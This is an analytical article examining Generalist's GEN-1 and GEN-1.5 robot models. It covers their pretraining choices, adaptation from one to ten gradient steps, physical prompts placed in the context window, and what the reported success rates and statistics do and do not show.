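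Generalist also showed GEN-1 working for long periods without human help. It packed blocks more than 1,800 times in a row, serviced over 200 robot vacuums and folded 86 T-shirts. Such runs are strong evidence of reliability, but they don't rule out a small failure rate. GEN-1 also packed 100 phones in a row, and a robot that failed 3% of the time would still do that in about one run out of 20.

Generalist acknowledges that GEN-1 did not reach the 99% figure on every task the company tried, and that some uses need greater speed or reliability. *This Week in Robotic Learning (TWIRL) #2*, a newsletter, notes that the company does not give the share of tasks that fell short, which could be small or a majority. It also calls box folding the only direct comparison with a competitor. In laundry, GEN-1 folded a long series of T-shirts. The newsletter calls an earlier result from a Physical Intelligence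 model more impressive, because that model folded varied clothes in a home that was new to it.

A 99% success rate can be too low for a factory. At 12.1 seconds per box, it means about one failure every 20 minutes of folding, compared with about one every 34 hours at 99.99%. Failures would also vary in severity, since GEN-1 sometimes improvised actions that nobody had demonstrated, which could be useful or unwanted.

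### Starting from scratch or from a vision-language model

Although Florence had helped invent VLAs, Generalist trained about 99% of GEN-1's parameters from scratch instead of starting from a network pretrained on images and text from the web.

Generalist (2026) calls vision-language training a "crutch" that helped while robotics had too little data of its own. The company argues that with half a million hours of recordings, it no longer needs a network that others designed for another purpose, and can change any part of the architecture or training. Barry adds that a network of a given size can hold only so much. He says Wikipedia doesn't contain the information about friction and the behaviour of objects that controlling a robot hand requires, just as people don't learn to ski by reading.

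Experiments that compare the two starting points mostly favour a pretrained vision-language model over random weights. *VLM4VLA* (2026) compared several networks trained from random weights with pretrained ones, keeping everything else the same. On Simpler-Bridge, a robot benchmark, one 3-billion-parameter network scored 48.00 with pretraining and 15.75 without it. *StarVLA-α* (2026) found that networks started from random weights did substantially worse on every benchmark it used. In *Rethinking VLM Representation for VLA Initialization* (2026), starting from random weights lowered performance by more than 20% on all benchmarks.

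These results contradict Generalist's position less than they seem to. The networks that started from random weights trained only on academic robot datasets, which are very small next to half a million hours. GEN-0 without pretraining also did badly, averaging 19%. The experiments show that a robot model needs broad pretraining of some kind. *Rethinking VLM Representation for VLA Initialization* found that pretraining on robot data helped too, though it worked best when it preserved what the network had learned from images and text. The paper also discusses earlier work which found that a better vision-language model does not reliably make a better robot policy.

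The stronger reason to start from a vision-language model is what it can help the robot understand. A robot told to clean a kitchen has to know which objects belong there and where they go, and Physical Intelligence trains its models on varied sources partly to teach them this. Its π0.7 model starts from Gemma3, a 4-billion-parameter vision-language model from Google. *π0.7* reports that the model follows varied instructions in kitchens and bedrooms it has not encountered. The model also folded a T-shirt on a type of robot for which the training data contained no laundry, about as well as expert teleoperators did on their first attempts with that robot. GEN-1 needed an hour of data from each new robot, although its tasks and the required reliability were different.

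A robot model that starts from a vision-language model can also benefit from more physical data. *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026) describes one whose success rate kept rising as its robot data grew from 3,000 to 20,000 hours.

Generalist's posts do not report a direct test, which would train both kinds of model on the company's full dataset. The closest is a small experiment that Barry described, from when Generalist had less data. The company tried removing the last 1% of parameters that came from elsewhere, and the model got worse. It has not repeated the experiment, though Barry suspects that it could now do without those parameters. He is open to web data, and expects video and language to be useful additions to a model that has first learned from physical work.

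## Learning a task in one to ten gradient steps

Generalist began pretraining GEN-1.5 alongside GEN-1 and continued after GEN-1 came out because every measure it tracked kept improving. By August 2026 the run had lasted more than eight months, so it started no later than December 2025. The model's prediction error on held-out recordings fell across three training phases and was still falling when GEN-1.5 was released.

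Generalist also changed the architecture and the training algorithms during the run, and some changes brought sudden gains. The falling error therefore reflects better methods as well as more data and computing power. In the GEN-0 scaling experiment, by contrast, the company held the model fixed and varied only the pretraining. 华尔街见闻's *Gen1.5 模型带来重要进展* points out that the company has published neither GEN-1.5's exact size nor a full training recipe, so outsiders can't tell how much each factor contributed.

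Prediction error is an unreliable guide to what a robot can do, so the team also tested the model on new tasks during training, with less and less fine-tuning. Teaching it a task took hundreds of gradient steps at first, then tens, and eventually a single step on one minute of data. Finally, the team skipped fine-tuning and put a demonstration in the context window, and the robot could still do some tasks. Generalist had not designed the model to learn in context. The company doesn't give success rates for the earlier stages, so it is unclear whether one step late in training worked as well as hundreds had before.

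### Ten steps and one step

The ten-step version takes ten ordinary gradient steps on sequences drawn from the five minutes of recordings. The learning rate and other settings are similar to those in pretraining, so the procedure is roughly a very short continuation of pretraining on one task.

Generalist did not tune the settings for this kind of adaptation, so the 83% average is not the best result from many configurations, and tuning might raise it.

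In the most extreme version, the model takes a single gradient step on sequences from one minute of data, or about ten demonstrations. The robot then succeeded 66.5% of the time on one held-out task. Success rose with larger batches and higher learning rates.

Both effects make sense when there is only one step. Each sequence gives a slightly different gradient, and averaging over a batch of B independent sequences shrinks the random part by a factor of √B, so a batch 16 times as large would have a quarter of the noise. Errors in individual batches partly cancel out over a long training run, but they can't in a single step. The benefit of larger batches is limited here because one minute of recording contains only so many different sequences.

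In a single gradient step, a higher learning rate moves the model further in the same direction. In the toy example of meta-learning above, a rate of 0.1 closed a fifth of the gap to the right weight in task A, and a rate of 0.5 would have closed all of it. But in task B, where the cup is further away and the gradients are larger, 0.5 would have overshot and left the weight three times as far from the target as before. The best rate can differ a lot between tasks, so a result from one task is a weak basis for choosing a general rate.

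The 66.5% result also doesn't establish that one gradient step beats a physical prompt, which averaged 59% over ten tasks, because the held-out task may have been easier than most of the ten. Generalist reports that in some cases a physical prompt did better than one to five gradient steps on the same demonstration data.

The two methods may also work differently inside the network. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) compared them in language models and found that fine-tuning shifted the network's internal activity in much the same direction for every input, while the effect of examples in the prompt depended more on the input. If robot models are similar, the effect of a physical prompt would also depend more on the input than the effect of a small weight update, so the two would not be interchangeable.

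### What a 0.15% change in the weights means

Ten gradient steps on held-out tasks changed GEN-1.5's weights by less than 0.15%. Generalist takes this as a sign that fine-tuning slightly rearranges knowledge the model already has, rather than building new representations.

The company's post doesn't give a formula for the percentage. The usual one, which *Reuse or Relearn?* (2026) applies to models of satellite data, is

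ρ = ‖ΔW‖ / ‖W‖

where W contains the pretrained weights, ΔW contains the changes, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squares. When Generalist fine-tuned GEN-1 for new tools, the change was between 2.5% and 11.4%, at least 16 times as large.

A small change in the weights was likely, however, because ten steps at an ordinary learning rate can't move them very far, whether or not the data is useful. The interesting result is that such a small change came with an 83% success rate.

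A small change in the weights can also have a large effect on behaviour. Suppose a network adds up 10,000 weights, and the robot reaches left if the total is negative and right if it is positive. If 5,005 of the weights are −1 and 4,995 are +1, the total is −10 and the robot reaches left. Adding 0.0015 to every weight changes each one by only 0.15%, but it raises the total by 15, to +5, and the robot reaches right. The effect is large because all the changes move the total in the same direction, and a network with billions of weights can combine far more of them.

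Experiments on other models also show that the size of a weight change is a poor predictor of its effect. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) compared similar fine-tuned language models after another round of training. The earlier fine-tuning had changed their weights by amounts that differed by only a few percent, but the performance they lost after the new round varied fivefold.

A small average change across the whole network can also include a large change in one part of it. In *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026), fine-tuning a model of orbital motion changed the early layers by less than 2% and the deep layers by more than 10%. The paper interprets this as fine-tuning overwriting the model's knowledge of physics. *Decoding Dynamic Visual Experience from Calcium Imaging via Cell-Pattern-Aware Pretraining* (2025) reports a change of only 0.183% in the main part of a neuroscience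 model, which is close to Generalist's figure. The paper interprets this as reuse of what the model had learned. But in the small output layer that makes the predictions, the biases (constants that the layer adds to its results) grew 12.4 times larger. Generalist's single percentage doesn't rule out a similarly large change in one part of GEN-1.5.

*TopoTuner* (2026) reports average weight changes of about 13% to 26% after full fine-tuning of three language models on school maths problems. These figures are not directly comparable with 0.15%, because the paper calculates a percentage change for each weight and then averages the percentages. A weight close to zero can easily double, which counts as a 100% change even though it barely affects ρ.

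The most serious problem for Generalist's inference is that even a network with no prior knowledge can learn with very little change to its weights. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) showed in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* that this "lazy training" depends on how strongly the output responds to the weights. If the output is w × x and x is 1, raising the output by 1 requires raising w by 1. If the output is 100 × w × x, raising w by 0.01 is enough. They found that almost any model can train this way, including one that starts from random weights.

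When the weights move this little, the network behaves approximately like a linear model:

f(θ + Δ) ≈ f(θ) + Df(θ)Δ

Df(θ) describes how the output responds to a small change in each weight. It stays fixed at its value before fine-tuning, so training can only recombine responses the network already had. All gradient training starts out close to behaving this way, and ten small steps probably don't change that, so Generalist is probably right that the ten steps build no new representations.

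A random network also has responses that training can recombine, so existing representations do not necessarily amount to knowledge of the task. But a random network usually performs poorly on new cases. Chizat and colleagues found that standard image-recognition networks did worse when trained in the lazy regime, where the weights barely change. GEN-1.5's weights also change very little, yet it handles objects in new positions, which suggests that pretraining gave it useful representations.

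### Better evidence that pretraining did most of the work

The drop in the number of gradient steps is more convincing evidence than the 0.15%. As pretraining continued, the model needed hundreds of steps, then tens, then one, so the additional pretraining and the changes made along the way apparently replaced some of the fine-tuning it had needed before.

Experiments on language models show how pretraining could have this effect. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) added small random numbers to the weights of pretrained models and counted how often performance on a task improved. Helpful changes were rare in small models and common in large ones. When they tried thousands of random changes and had the 50 best resulting models vote on each answer, the result was often as good as that of standard methods with hundreds of training steps. The same procedure achieved almost nothing with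 models that had not been pretrained. Gan and Isola conclude that ordinary pretraining produces starting weights similar to those MAML is designed to find.

They also looked for the cause in a much smaller network that predicts how a curve continues. Without pretraining, small random changes to its weights had almost no effect on the predictions. After pretraining on many kinds of curve, such changes produced a wide range of continuations, some of which fitted the test curve well. After pretraining on straight lines alone, the network already predicted straight lines almost perfectly, and random changes added little. Variety in pretraining therefore mattered, which fits Generalist's emphasis on diverse recordings.

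Part of the improvement in the language models was superficial. On a set of school maths problems, 19.0% of the questions became correct only because the answer was now in the right format, while 12.3% became correct after the original answer had been wrong. A robot could gain in a similar way. If it can already twist and pull, a few gradient steps may do little more than select the action the user wants, which would be useful but wouldn't teach it a new skill.

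Gröger and colleagues tested more directly whether a model already has an ability before training. They froze a language model and trained only one vector per layer, added to the network's internal activity. Each vector was the same for every input, so any difference between the answers to two questions had to come from the frozen model. Across 17 tasks and 18 models, training these vectors raised average accuracy from 62.0% to 74.6%, as much as a standard form of fine-tuning did.

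They repeated the test on checkpoints (saved copies) of one model from different stages of pretraining. In early checkpoints, the constant vector helped the model sort texts into categories but not answer science questions, where the adapted model did no better than always giving the most common answer. The vector began to help with science questions only much later in pretraining. The same test on GEN-1.5's checkpoints could show when it became able to do each physical task.

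Even this test has an exception, because a very small change can add new information if the model already has a way to use it. Gröger and colleagues also tested made-up rules, such as a letter cipher that no model could have known from pretraining, and a constant vector could store those as well. The frozen model was already able to use a table, so the vector only had to supply one. For a robot, the new information could be the order in which to pack parts.

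If Generalist's explanation is right, a few gradient steps should work less well the less a task resembles anything in pretraining. Jim Fan raised a similar caution about learning from a single demonstration, according to 华尔街见闻. Fan leads robotics research at Nvidia, which is an investor in Generalist. Generalist could test the prediction by sorting test tasks by their similarity to the pretraining recordings and comparing success rates.

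The company also reports that adaptation moves the weights in a different direction for each task. It shows this on a flat map whose layout reflects the distances between the adapted sets of weights, with the pretrained model at the centre. The different directions don't by themselves show that the model learned separate skills, because two random directions in a space with a billion dimensions are almost always nearly at right angles. Two runs on the same task with different batches might also look quite different. A more useful test would check whether repeated runs on one task end up closer together than runs on different tasks.

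Separate directions are plausible because, in Gan and Isola's results, the random changes that helped most with one task tended to hurt on others. A user who wants to train the model for ten steps on each of several tasks may need to store a set of weights for each task and switch between them, while a physical prompt needs only a short recording.

### From an hour of data to a few seconds

Generalist suggests thinking of few-step adaptation as test-time training, in which a model already in use takes gradient steps on data for the case it is about to handle. Test-time training commonly takes tens of steps, so GEN-1.5 is at the low end in computation. But it needs more from the user than some versions, which can train on the new input alone, without an example of the right answer. GEN-1.5 needs recordings of someone doing the task. Somebody also has to screw the lid back onto the jar between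 demonstrations, around 50 times for the ten-step version, which could easily take longer than the training itself.

The amount of task data has fallen a great deal since GEN-1, but so has the success rate.

| Method | Data for each task | Gradient steps | Success rate | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEN-1 with full post-training | About 1 hour of robot data | Not published | 99% | Vacuum servicing, box folding and phone packing |
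| GEN-1.5, ten steps | 5 minutes, about 50 demonstrations | 10 | 83% on average | Ten short-horizon tasks |
| GEN-1.5, one step | 1 minute, about 10 demonstrations | 1 | 66.5% | One held-out task |
| GEN-1.5, physical prompt | 3 to 12 seconds, one demonstration | 0 | 59% on average | Ten short-horizon tasks |

Five minutes is a twelfth of GEN-1's hour, and a single demonstration is between 1/300 and 1/1,200 of it. These ratios overstate the progress because GEN-1's hour served a different goal. It was part of post-training, a broader process that also used reinforcement learning and aimed to make the model dependable at one job. The GEN-1.5 tests measured how soon a robot could make a competent first attempt.

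The tasks also differ. Folding a box takes a series of movements, and a robot that is fairly good at each one can still fail often at the whole task. If a robot succeeds at each of five movements 83% of the time and can't recover from mistakes, it completes the job only 39% of the time. To complete the job 99% of the time, it would have to succeed at each movement about 99.8% of the time. The GEN-1.5 results don't show how much data that would take.

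GEN-1.5 also learned at least one task, sweeping a block into a bowl, from a different kind of data. Its five minutes of data were recordings of people, which are cheaper to collect than robot data. GEN-1 needed its hour of robot data partly to learn to control the robot, which GEN-1.5 can do without fine-tuning. Generalist's post doesn't explain how GEN-1.5 acquired this ability.

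## Giving GEN-1.5 a task by placing a demonstration in its context

With a physical prompt, even the single gradient step is unnecessary.

### From recording to movement

The user first records the task, which according to Generalist can be done by a person using a pair of handheld grippers or taken from an earlier rollout by the robot. Paxton (2026), in *In-Context Learning Results Hint at a “GPT Moment” for Robotics*, suggests that the perfect way to specify a task might be a single demonstration on the same hardware in a new context. A rollout fits that description, and a handheld recording comes close if the handheld grippers match the robot's.

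A rollout is only available if the robot has already done the task, perhaps with fine-tuned weights. One use would be to pass the task on to a robot that still has the original weights.

The operator then chooses a clip in a drag-and-drop interface, which inserts the clip into the context window. In a live recording, an operator uses the interface to teach the robot two tasks in a row, first to unzip a pencil pouch and then to take money out of it. The robot starts as soon as the clip is in place.

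While the robot attempts the task, the context window holds both the clip and a rolling record of the robot's video, proprioception and data from other sensors that Generalist doesn't name. The model also accepts language, but the company doesn't say whether operators added written instructions to the demonstrations in its tests. The model outputs 100 actions per second during the attempt.

Much of the architecture is unpublished. The Chinese technology outlet 极客公园 (GeekPark, 2026), in *Gen1.5模型带来重要进展*, notes that Generalist has not disclosed what share of GEN-1.5's parameters it trained from scratch, though it did for GEN-1. Generalist also has not described how the network uses the clip. Huang and colleagues, who classify robot systems by what they do with their context, list GEN-1.5's use as unspecified.

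A common method is attention, in which the network looks up the parts of the demonstration that matter at the current moment. Huang and colleagues give a typical form, which in simplified notation is

w_i = exp(s(h, d_i)) / Σ_k exp(s(h, d_k))

r = Σ_i w_i e(d_i)

Here d_i is one moment of the demonstration and h is the live history. The learned score s is higher for moments that are more relevant now, and the weights w_i add up to 1. The network encodes each moment as e(d_i), and the weighted sum r of these encodings helps determine the next action.

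Suppose the hand in a demonstration reaches for a lid, twists it and lifts it off. If the robot is gripping the lid, the scores for these three moments might be 0, 2 and 0. The weights would then be about 11%, 79% and 11%, so the twisting moment would have the most influence. Once the lid is loose, the scores change and the lifting moment has the most influence.

A network could instead compress the whole demonstration into one fixed summary. This takes less computation, but the summary may lose details such as the order of the steps, and the policy has to infer the current stage of the task from the live input.

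### How the 30-second window limits a task

The demonstration and the live record share 30 seconds, so a longer demonstration leaves the model with less memory of its own attempt.

| Demonstrations in the window | Action time points they span | Seconds left for live input |
|---|---|---|
| One of 3 seconds | 300 | 27 |
| One of 6 seconds | 600 | 24 |
| One of 12 seconds | 1,200 | 18 |
| Two of 12 seconds | 2,400 | 6 |

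With a 6-second demonstration, the live part of the window is full after 24 seconds. From then on, each new moment replaces the oldest live one. Forty seconds into the attempt, the model can use the demonstration and the last 24 seconds, but nothing from the first 16.

If the robot works at the demonstrator's speed, a full demonstration and a full attempt fit in the 30-second window only for tasks of up to 15 seconds. A 20-second demonstration leaves 10 seconds, so by the end of the attempt the first half of the demonstration has dropped out of the window. A 30-second demonstration would leave no room for a current camera image, and a one-minute task doesn't fit in the window as a single recording at normal speed.

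The lost memory matters more when the latest image doesn't show how much of the task is done. A robot twisting off a lid can see whether the lid is still on, but a robot putting three scoops of coffee into an opaque pot can't see how many it has already added. If each scoop takes 10 seconds and the model has 6 seconds of live memory, the first scoop is no longer in that memory by the time the robot finishes the second.

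In *RoboICL*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured a similar trade-off in a different system, which uses OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra to control a simulated two-armed robot. They gave the model 24 short blocks of recorded interaction, divided between one demonstration and the robot's current attempt. They scored each attempt from 0 to 100, with partial credit for progress.

The average score was 57.5 with 8 blocks for the demonstration and 16 for the attempt. It was 80.25 with 12 blocks for each, and 80 with 16 for the demonstration and 8 for the attempt. With 22 for the demonstration and 2 for the attempt, it fell to 60.75. Each average covers only 20 layouts, but the first and last are far below the middle two.

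The low score for 8 blocks is weak evidence about short GEN-1.5 prompts. In RoboICL, fewer blocks meant a sparser sample of the same demonstration, whereas a 3-second physical prompt is a complete recording of a short task. The low score for 22 blocks is more relevant because it suggests that a detailed demonstration doesn't make up for the robot losing nearly all memory of its own attempt.

RoboICL also saves space by keeping moments from throughout the attempt, including the first and the latest. This scored 80.25, compared with 73.5 when the system kept the first block and the 11 most recent ones. A similar scheme might let GEN-1.5 do longer tasks without a longer window. But it would leave gaps in the live record, and GEN-1.5 was trained on continuous recordings.

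### The jump between the demonstration and the live scene

Every physical prompt already contains at least one such gap. For example, a demonstration may end with a marker in a cup, and the next moment in the window has the marker back on the table and the cup in a different place. Pretraining never contained a jump like this, because Generalist took continuous stretches at random from its recordings, and in a continuous recording the marker stays in the cup until something moves it.

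To succeed, the model has to use the first part of the context window as an example and the rest as the current situation. If it treated the window as one continuous event, it might produce whatever usually follows a finished task, such as moving the hands away. Or it might continue from the demonstrator's last hand position, which is unrelated to where the robot's grippers are now.

Generalist built no special system for packing examples into the context during pretraining, although Paxton writes that developers often have to train robot models to use a prompt. The company has only tentative explanations for why GEN-1.5 can use a demonstration in its context without such a system. One is that everyday work is repetitive.

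Wherever Liu and colleagues' RoboICL leaves out part of a recording, it inserts a text record of the gap so that the model doesn't treat two separate moments as consecutive. Generalist describes no equivalent. It could measure how the jump affects success by comparing demonstrations from the robot's own table with demonstrations of the same task from another room. If success is lower with the second kind, the model has trouble with the change of setting.

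### What the model has to infer

The recording has no label for the goal. If a person takes the lid off a jar, the jar may also slide a few centimetres and the person's sleeve may brush a pen. The model has to pick out the open jar as the goal, then produce movements that suit the new positions of the jar and lid.

The last part is harder than shifting the recorded motion. For one object that has moved without turning, the simplest rule is

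new hand position = recorded hand position + (object's new position − object's old position)

Suppose that in the demonstration the marker is 20 cm from the left edge of the table and the cup is 50 cm from it. When the robot does the task, the marker is at 10 cm and the cup is at 55 cm, so the robot has to grasp the marker at 10 cm and release it at 55 cm. Copying the demonstrated motion exactly would close the gripper at 20 cm, where there is no marker. Shifting the whole motion 10 cm to the left would grasp the marker but release it at 40 cm, 15 cm short of the cup.

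Huang and colleagues describe the general form of this rule, which includes rotation, and note that choosing the reference object is part of interpreting the task. MT3 calculates such shifts explicitly. GEN-1.5 outputs actions directly, but its movements must roughly match those the calculation would produce.

Shifting also isn't enough when the objects differ in size. Liu and colleagues gave RoboICL three demonstrations of folding a towel and tested it on a real robot arm. RoboICL scored 100 with the towel from the demonstrations and 90 with an unfamiliar one, but only 40 with a larger towel. It still attempted the right kind of fold, but it may have followed the demonstrated motion too closely. They ran only five trials per towel.

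A demonstration in the context window can lower a robot's success rate. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026), GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 22.9% of 340 simulated attempts without a demonstration. It succeeded in 17.9% with one demonstration of images and gripper positions, and in 12.9% with a text demonstration. The paper suggests that precise movement may have been the main difficulty, in which case more information about the task would not help much. The format or the longer input could also be responsible for the drop, according to the paper.

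The format probably matters, because Liu and colleagues got a better result from the same model. Their average score on ten simulated tasks rose from 45.6 without a demonstration to 60.6 with one, but the score for sorting objects fell from 100 to 71. GEN-1.5 has an advantage because a physical prompt consists of the kinds of sensor data and actions it trained on, while a general-purpose model has to work with actions written out as numbers.

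### Chaining two prompts

Generalist also put demonstrations of two different tasks in the context window together, one of unzipping a pencil pouch and the other of taking money out of it. The company had recorded them separately, with no transition between them. The robot did both tasks in one continuous sequence. Between the tasks, it repositioned its hands, changed its grip and recovered from errors, using movements that were in neither demonstration.

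Generalist gives no success rate for this. If a robot completed each half 59% of the time, the average for single prompts, and the halves were independent, it would complete both about 35% of the time. The true figure could be higher if these two tasks are easier than average, or lower if the transition between them often fails.

The example is good evidence that the model can connect two tasks, but weak evidence that it follows the order of the demonstrations. The money is inside the pouch, so the robot has to open the pouch first whatever order the demonstrations are in. A stronger test would use two tasks that are possible in either order, such as opening a book and stacking two cups, and then swap the demonstrations. If the robot also swaps the tasks, the order of the demonstrations controls what it does. Another useful test would include only the unzipping demonstration, to check that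 the robot doesn't take the money out anyway.

Generalist hopes that users will be able to build longer tasks by combining short demonstrations from a small library, much as people combine instructions in a text prompt. A library of 20 demonstrations gives 380 ordered pairs, so a user would have to record only 20 clips instead of 380.

The window is the main obstacle. Three demonstrations of 9 seconds leave 3 seconds of live memory, and a fourth would not fit. Five demonstrations of 3 seconds would leave 15 seconds, so very short clips are the most useful. An operator or another program could also replace each demonstration when the robot finishes that step. The window would then no longer limit the total length of the task, but something outside the model would have to detect when each step was complete.

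### Prompts recorded in a simulator

In another example, the demonstration comes entirely from a simulator, and a real robot then does the task. The simulated robot can follow a script, run a policy trained by reinforcement learning, or be steered by a person. GEN-1.5's pretraining included no simulated video or physics, so the rendered images were a new kind of input for the model.

Zero-shot sim-to-real transfer usually means training a policy on a task in a simulator, often over a very large number of attempts, and then running it on a real robot without any real data for that task. That training changes the policy's weights, whereas GEN-1.5 takes the simulated demonstration only as an input and has not trained on the task in either the simulator or the real world.

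Unrealistic friction in a simulator should do less harm when the simulator is used for a demonstration than when it is used for training. If a simulated lid turns too easily, a policy trained on it may learn to twist too weakly. GEN-1.5 learned its movements from recordings of real objects, so a simulated demonstration mainly has to make the task clear, although the model could still copy too much of the simulated motion. Vosylius and Johns did the reverse with Instant Policy, training it mostly in simulation and then giving it real demonstrations.

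Generalist reports that the robot could also do the prompted task with different hands and with objects in new positions and sizes, but gives no success rate. It says that simulation can replace physical demonstrations for "a subset of tasks", which it doesn't list.

For many simple tasks, simulation would save little work. A person with handheld grippers can record twisting off a lid in a few seconds, but someone has to build a virtual jar, with a threaded lid, before a simulated robot can open it. Simulated prompts would be more useful when a simulation of the scene already exists, when the real objects are far away, or when a program needs to generate many demonstrations.

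### Prompts from bare hands

The easiest demonstration for a user would need no equipment. Generalist reports that "in some cases" a person can do a task with bare hands in front of the robot's cameras, and the robot can reproduce it immediately afterwards. The company gives no success rate and doesn't list the tasks that worked, but "in some cases" implies that others didn't.

A demonstration with bare hands gives the model less information than one with a handheld gripper. The gripper records its own movement and how far it is open, in a form close to the commands the robot needs. With only a video of a hand, the model has to infer the movement from the images and find an equivalent for two grippers, which may be difficult if the person used several fingers at once. The robot in Finn and colleagues' experiment also did worse without recorded actions, even though its videos showed a robot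 arm.

*In-Context Robot Learning with VLM Agents* (2026) gives human videos to general-purpose vision-language models, which then choose from a set of robot tools and fill in their settings. The tools carry out the movement, so the model mainly has to understand the task, whereas GEN-1.5 also has to produce the movement.

Generalist doesn't explain whether an operator selects the bare-hand demonstration as a clip or the robot's cameras add it to the rolling record. If the cameras add it, the start of a 6-second demonstration would drop out of the window 24 seconds after the person finished, and all of it would be gone after 30. The person would have to reset the objects and let the robot complete the task within that time.

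### Why prompted skills are more brittle

Generalist says that skills learned in context are currently more brittle than those from fine-tuned models. A brittle skill works under familiar conditions but fails more often when something changes, such as the lighting or an object's position. The company says a prompted robot can still cope with some changes, improvise and recover from mistakes. It has not published a test of how quickly the success rate falls as conditions become less like those in the demonstration.

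The difference is plausible because one demonstration contains so little variation. Fifty demonstrations can show a jar in 50 positions, with several grips and a few corrected mistakes, and fine-tuning can use what they have in common. With one demonstration, the model has to rely on pretraining for all of that variation, and misidentifying the goal or the relevant object affects the whole attempt.

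Experiments with other systems also suggest that in-context learning is most useful when examples are scarce. Huang and colleagues report that Keypoint Action Tokens was competitive with a trained policy when there were few demonstrations but fell behind when there were more. They also discuss REGENT, an agent that uses retrieved examples. On simulated bodies new to it, REGENT with fixed weights did worse than a method that simply replayed the retrieved actions, and fine-tuning improved REGENT's performance.

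Generalist presents prompting as a fast way to reach a basic level of skill that later training can refine. Its standard for a finished skill is "mastery", GEN-1's 99% average success rate. A prompted robot could help collect some of the data for that later training. At a 59% success rate, it would need about 85 attempts to produce 50 successful recordings, although someone would still have to reset the objects and remove the failures. Those recordings would mostly show situations the robot could already handle, so people might still need to demonstrate the difficult ones.

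## The ten-task test and what its success rates measure

IoT Tech News lists the ten tasks on which Generalist tested GEN-1.5. The robot had to twist the lid off a glass jar, unzip a pencil pouch, take money out of a purse, open the cover of a book, fold paper, stack two cups, flip a phone upside down, remove a vacuum pad, brush a cube into a bowl and sweep up trash with a brush.

With one demonstration in the context window and the pretrained weights unchanged, the robot succeeded 59% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. After ten gradient steps on about 50 demonstrations per task, the average was 83%, with a standard deviation of 9 points. Generalist reports that a physical prompt sometimes did better than one to five gradient steps on the same demonstration data.

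The ten tasks are all short but involve quite different movements, including twisting, pulling, folding and using a tool, although two use a brush. GeekPark points out that it is still unknown whether prompting works with complicated soft objects, long tasks or completely unfamiliar scenes. Generalist doesn't explain how it chose the ten, so the averages describe only these tasks, not short tasks in general. The company did not deliberately include the tasks in the pretraining data, but recordings from homes and warehouses could easily show people opening jars and zips.

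### What is missing from the description of the test

The text of Generalist's post gives the two averages, the length of the demonstrations, the amount of training data and the number of gradient steps. It doesn't give a success rate for each task, the number of rollouts per task or the rule for scoring them.

The scoring rule could change the results considerably. Suppose the robot loosens a lid, drops it back on the jar, and lifts it off 40 seconds later. The attempt would count as a failure under a 30-second limit but as a success with no limit. Because GEN-1.5 often recovers from its own mistakes, a generous time limit would raise its success rate. Partial credit would also raise the average, as it did when Fu and colleagues gave half marks for picking up the right object without placing it.

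How far the objects moved between the demonstration and the attempt also matters. GeekPark reports that the robot worked with new object positions and starting states, but gives no distances. A robot could play back the recorded motion and still get the cube into a wide bowl that had moved two centimetres, but not into one that had moved 30. Generalist could measure how often playback alone succeeds by replaying each demonstration's actions without the model. Huang and colleagues describe a benchmark, LMAct, that includes replay controls of this kind.

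It is also unclear whether every rollout of a task used the same demonstration. Some recordings are probably clearer than others, so if the team tried several clips and kept the one that worked best, the 59% would overstate the success rate a user would get from a first recording. In the GEN-0 robot trials, the evaluators didn't know which version of the model they were scoring, but the post doesn't mention whether this was also true for GEN-1.5.

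Generalist doesn't explain what the standard deviations describe. They probably show how much the success rate varied across the ten tasks, but they could also show how much it varied between repeated rounds of the whole test. They can't describe individual rollouts scored as success or failure, because at a 59% success rate those have a standard deviation of 49 percentage points.

### How much luck affects the rates

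A robot with a fixed chance of success will still get different results in different batches of attempts. If p is the true success rate and n is the number of independent rollouts, the standard deviation of the measured rate is

σ = √(p(1 − p) / n)

For a true success rate of 59% and 20 rollouts, the standard error is √(0.59 × 0.41 / 20), or about 0.11, so the measured rate would typically be off by about 11 points through luck alone. In about three-quarters of such batches, the robot would succeed 10 to 14 times, for a measured rate of 50% to 70%.

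Generalist reports a standard deviation of 10 points. If that is the spread across tasks and the company ran 20 rollouts per task, luck alone would produce a slightly larger spread, so the ten tasks could all be equally hard for the robot. With 100 rollouts per task, luck would account for only about 5 points, and most of the spread would come from real differences between tasks. The number of rollouts is unlikely to be very small on this reading, because with five per task, luck would produce a spread of about 22 points, more than twice the reported one.

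Ranking the tasks by success rate is risky because chance alone can produce large gaps. Among ten equally hard tasks with 20 rollouts each, the best and worst measured rates would differ by about 34 points on average. If the robot's best result were opening the jar in 15 of 20 rollouts and its worst were flipping the phone in 8 of 20, that gap would not be good evidence that opening the jar is easier.

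The same problem affects the statement that prompting sometimes beat one to five gradient steps. Generalist doesn't say how often this happened or by how much. If the true success rate on every task were 59% with a prompt and 70% after a few gradient steps, the prompt would still come out ahead on about two of the ten tasks with 20 rollouts per method. An 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference on a single task would require roughly 360 rollouts per method.

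Averages over all ten tasks are much more reliable. With 20 rollouts per task, each average would be based on 200 rollouts, and chance would typically shift the difference between the two averages by about 4 points. The actual difference is 24 points, so the robot almost certainly did better on these tasks after the ten steps.

If the "±10" is the standard deviation across the ten tasks, it is not the margin of error on the 59% average. The standard error of that average would be 10/√10, or about 3 points. That figure applies to other tasks only if they resemble the ten in the test, and the average on much harder tasks could be far lower.

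### Why 59% against 83% is not a contest between prompting and training

The fine-tuned model had a higher average success rate than the prompted one, but it also had between 25 and 100 times as much recorded demonstration. It could have done better because training is a better way to use demonstrations than prompting, because it had more of them, or both.

Generalist compares its results with those of GPT-3, which averaged about 45% across a set of language tasks when given one example and up to about 65% when given around 100. GPT-3's examples were all in the prompt and its weights stayed the same, so its improvement came from the extra examples. GEN-1.5's improvement came with both extra examples and new weights.

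Putting the published results in a grid makes the gaps visible.

| Demonstrations of the task | In the context window | Through gradient steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% on average over ten tasks | No average published |
| 2 to 4 | No success rate published | No success rate published |
| About 10 | Too long for the window at 6 seconds each | 66.5% on one task, after one step |
| About 50 | Too long for the window | 83% on average over ten tasks, after ten steps |

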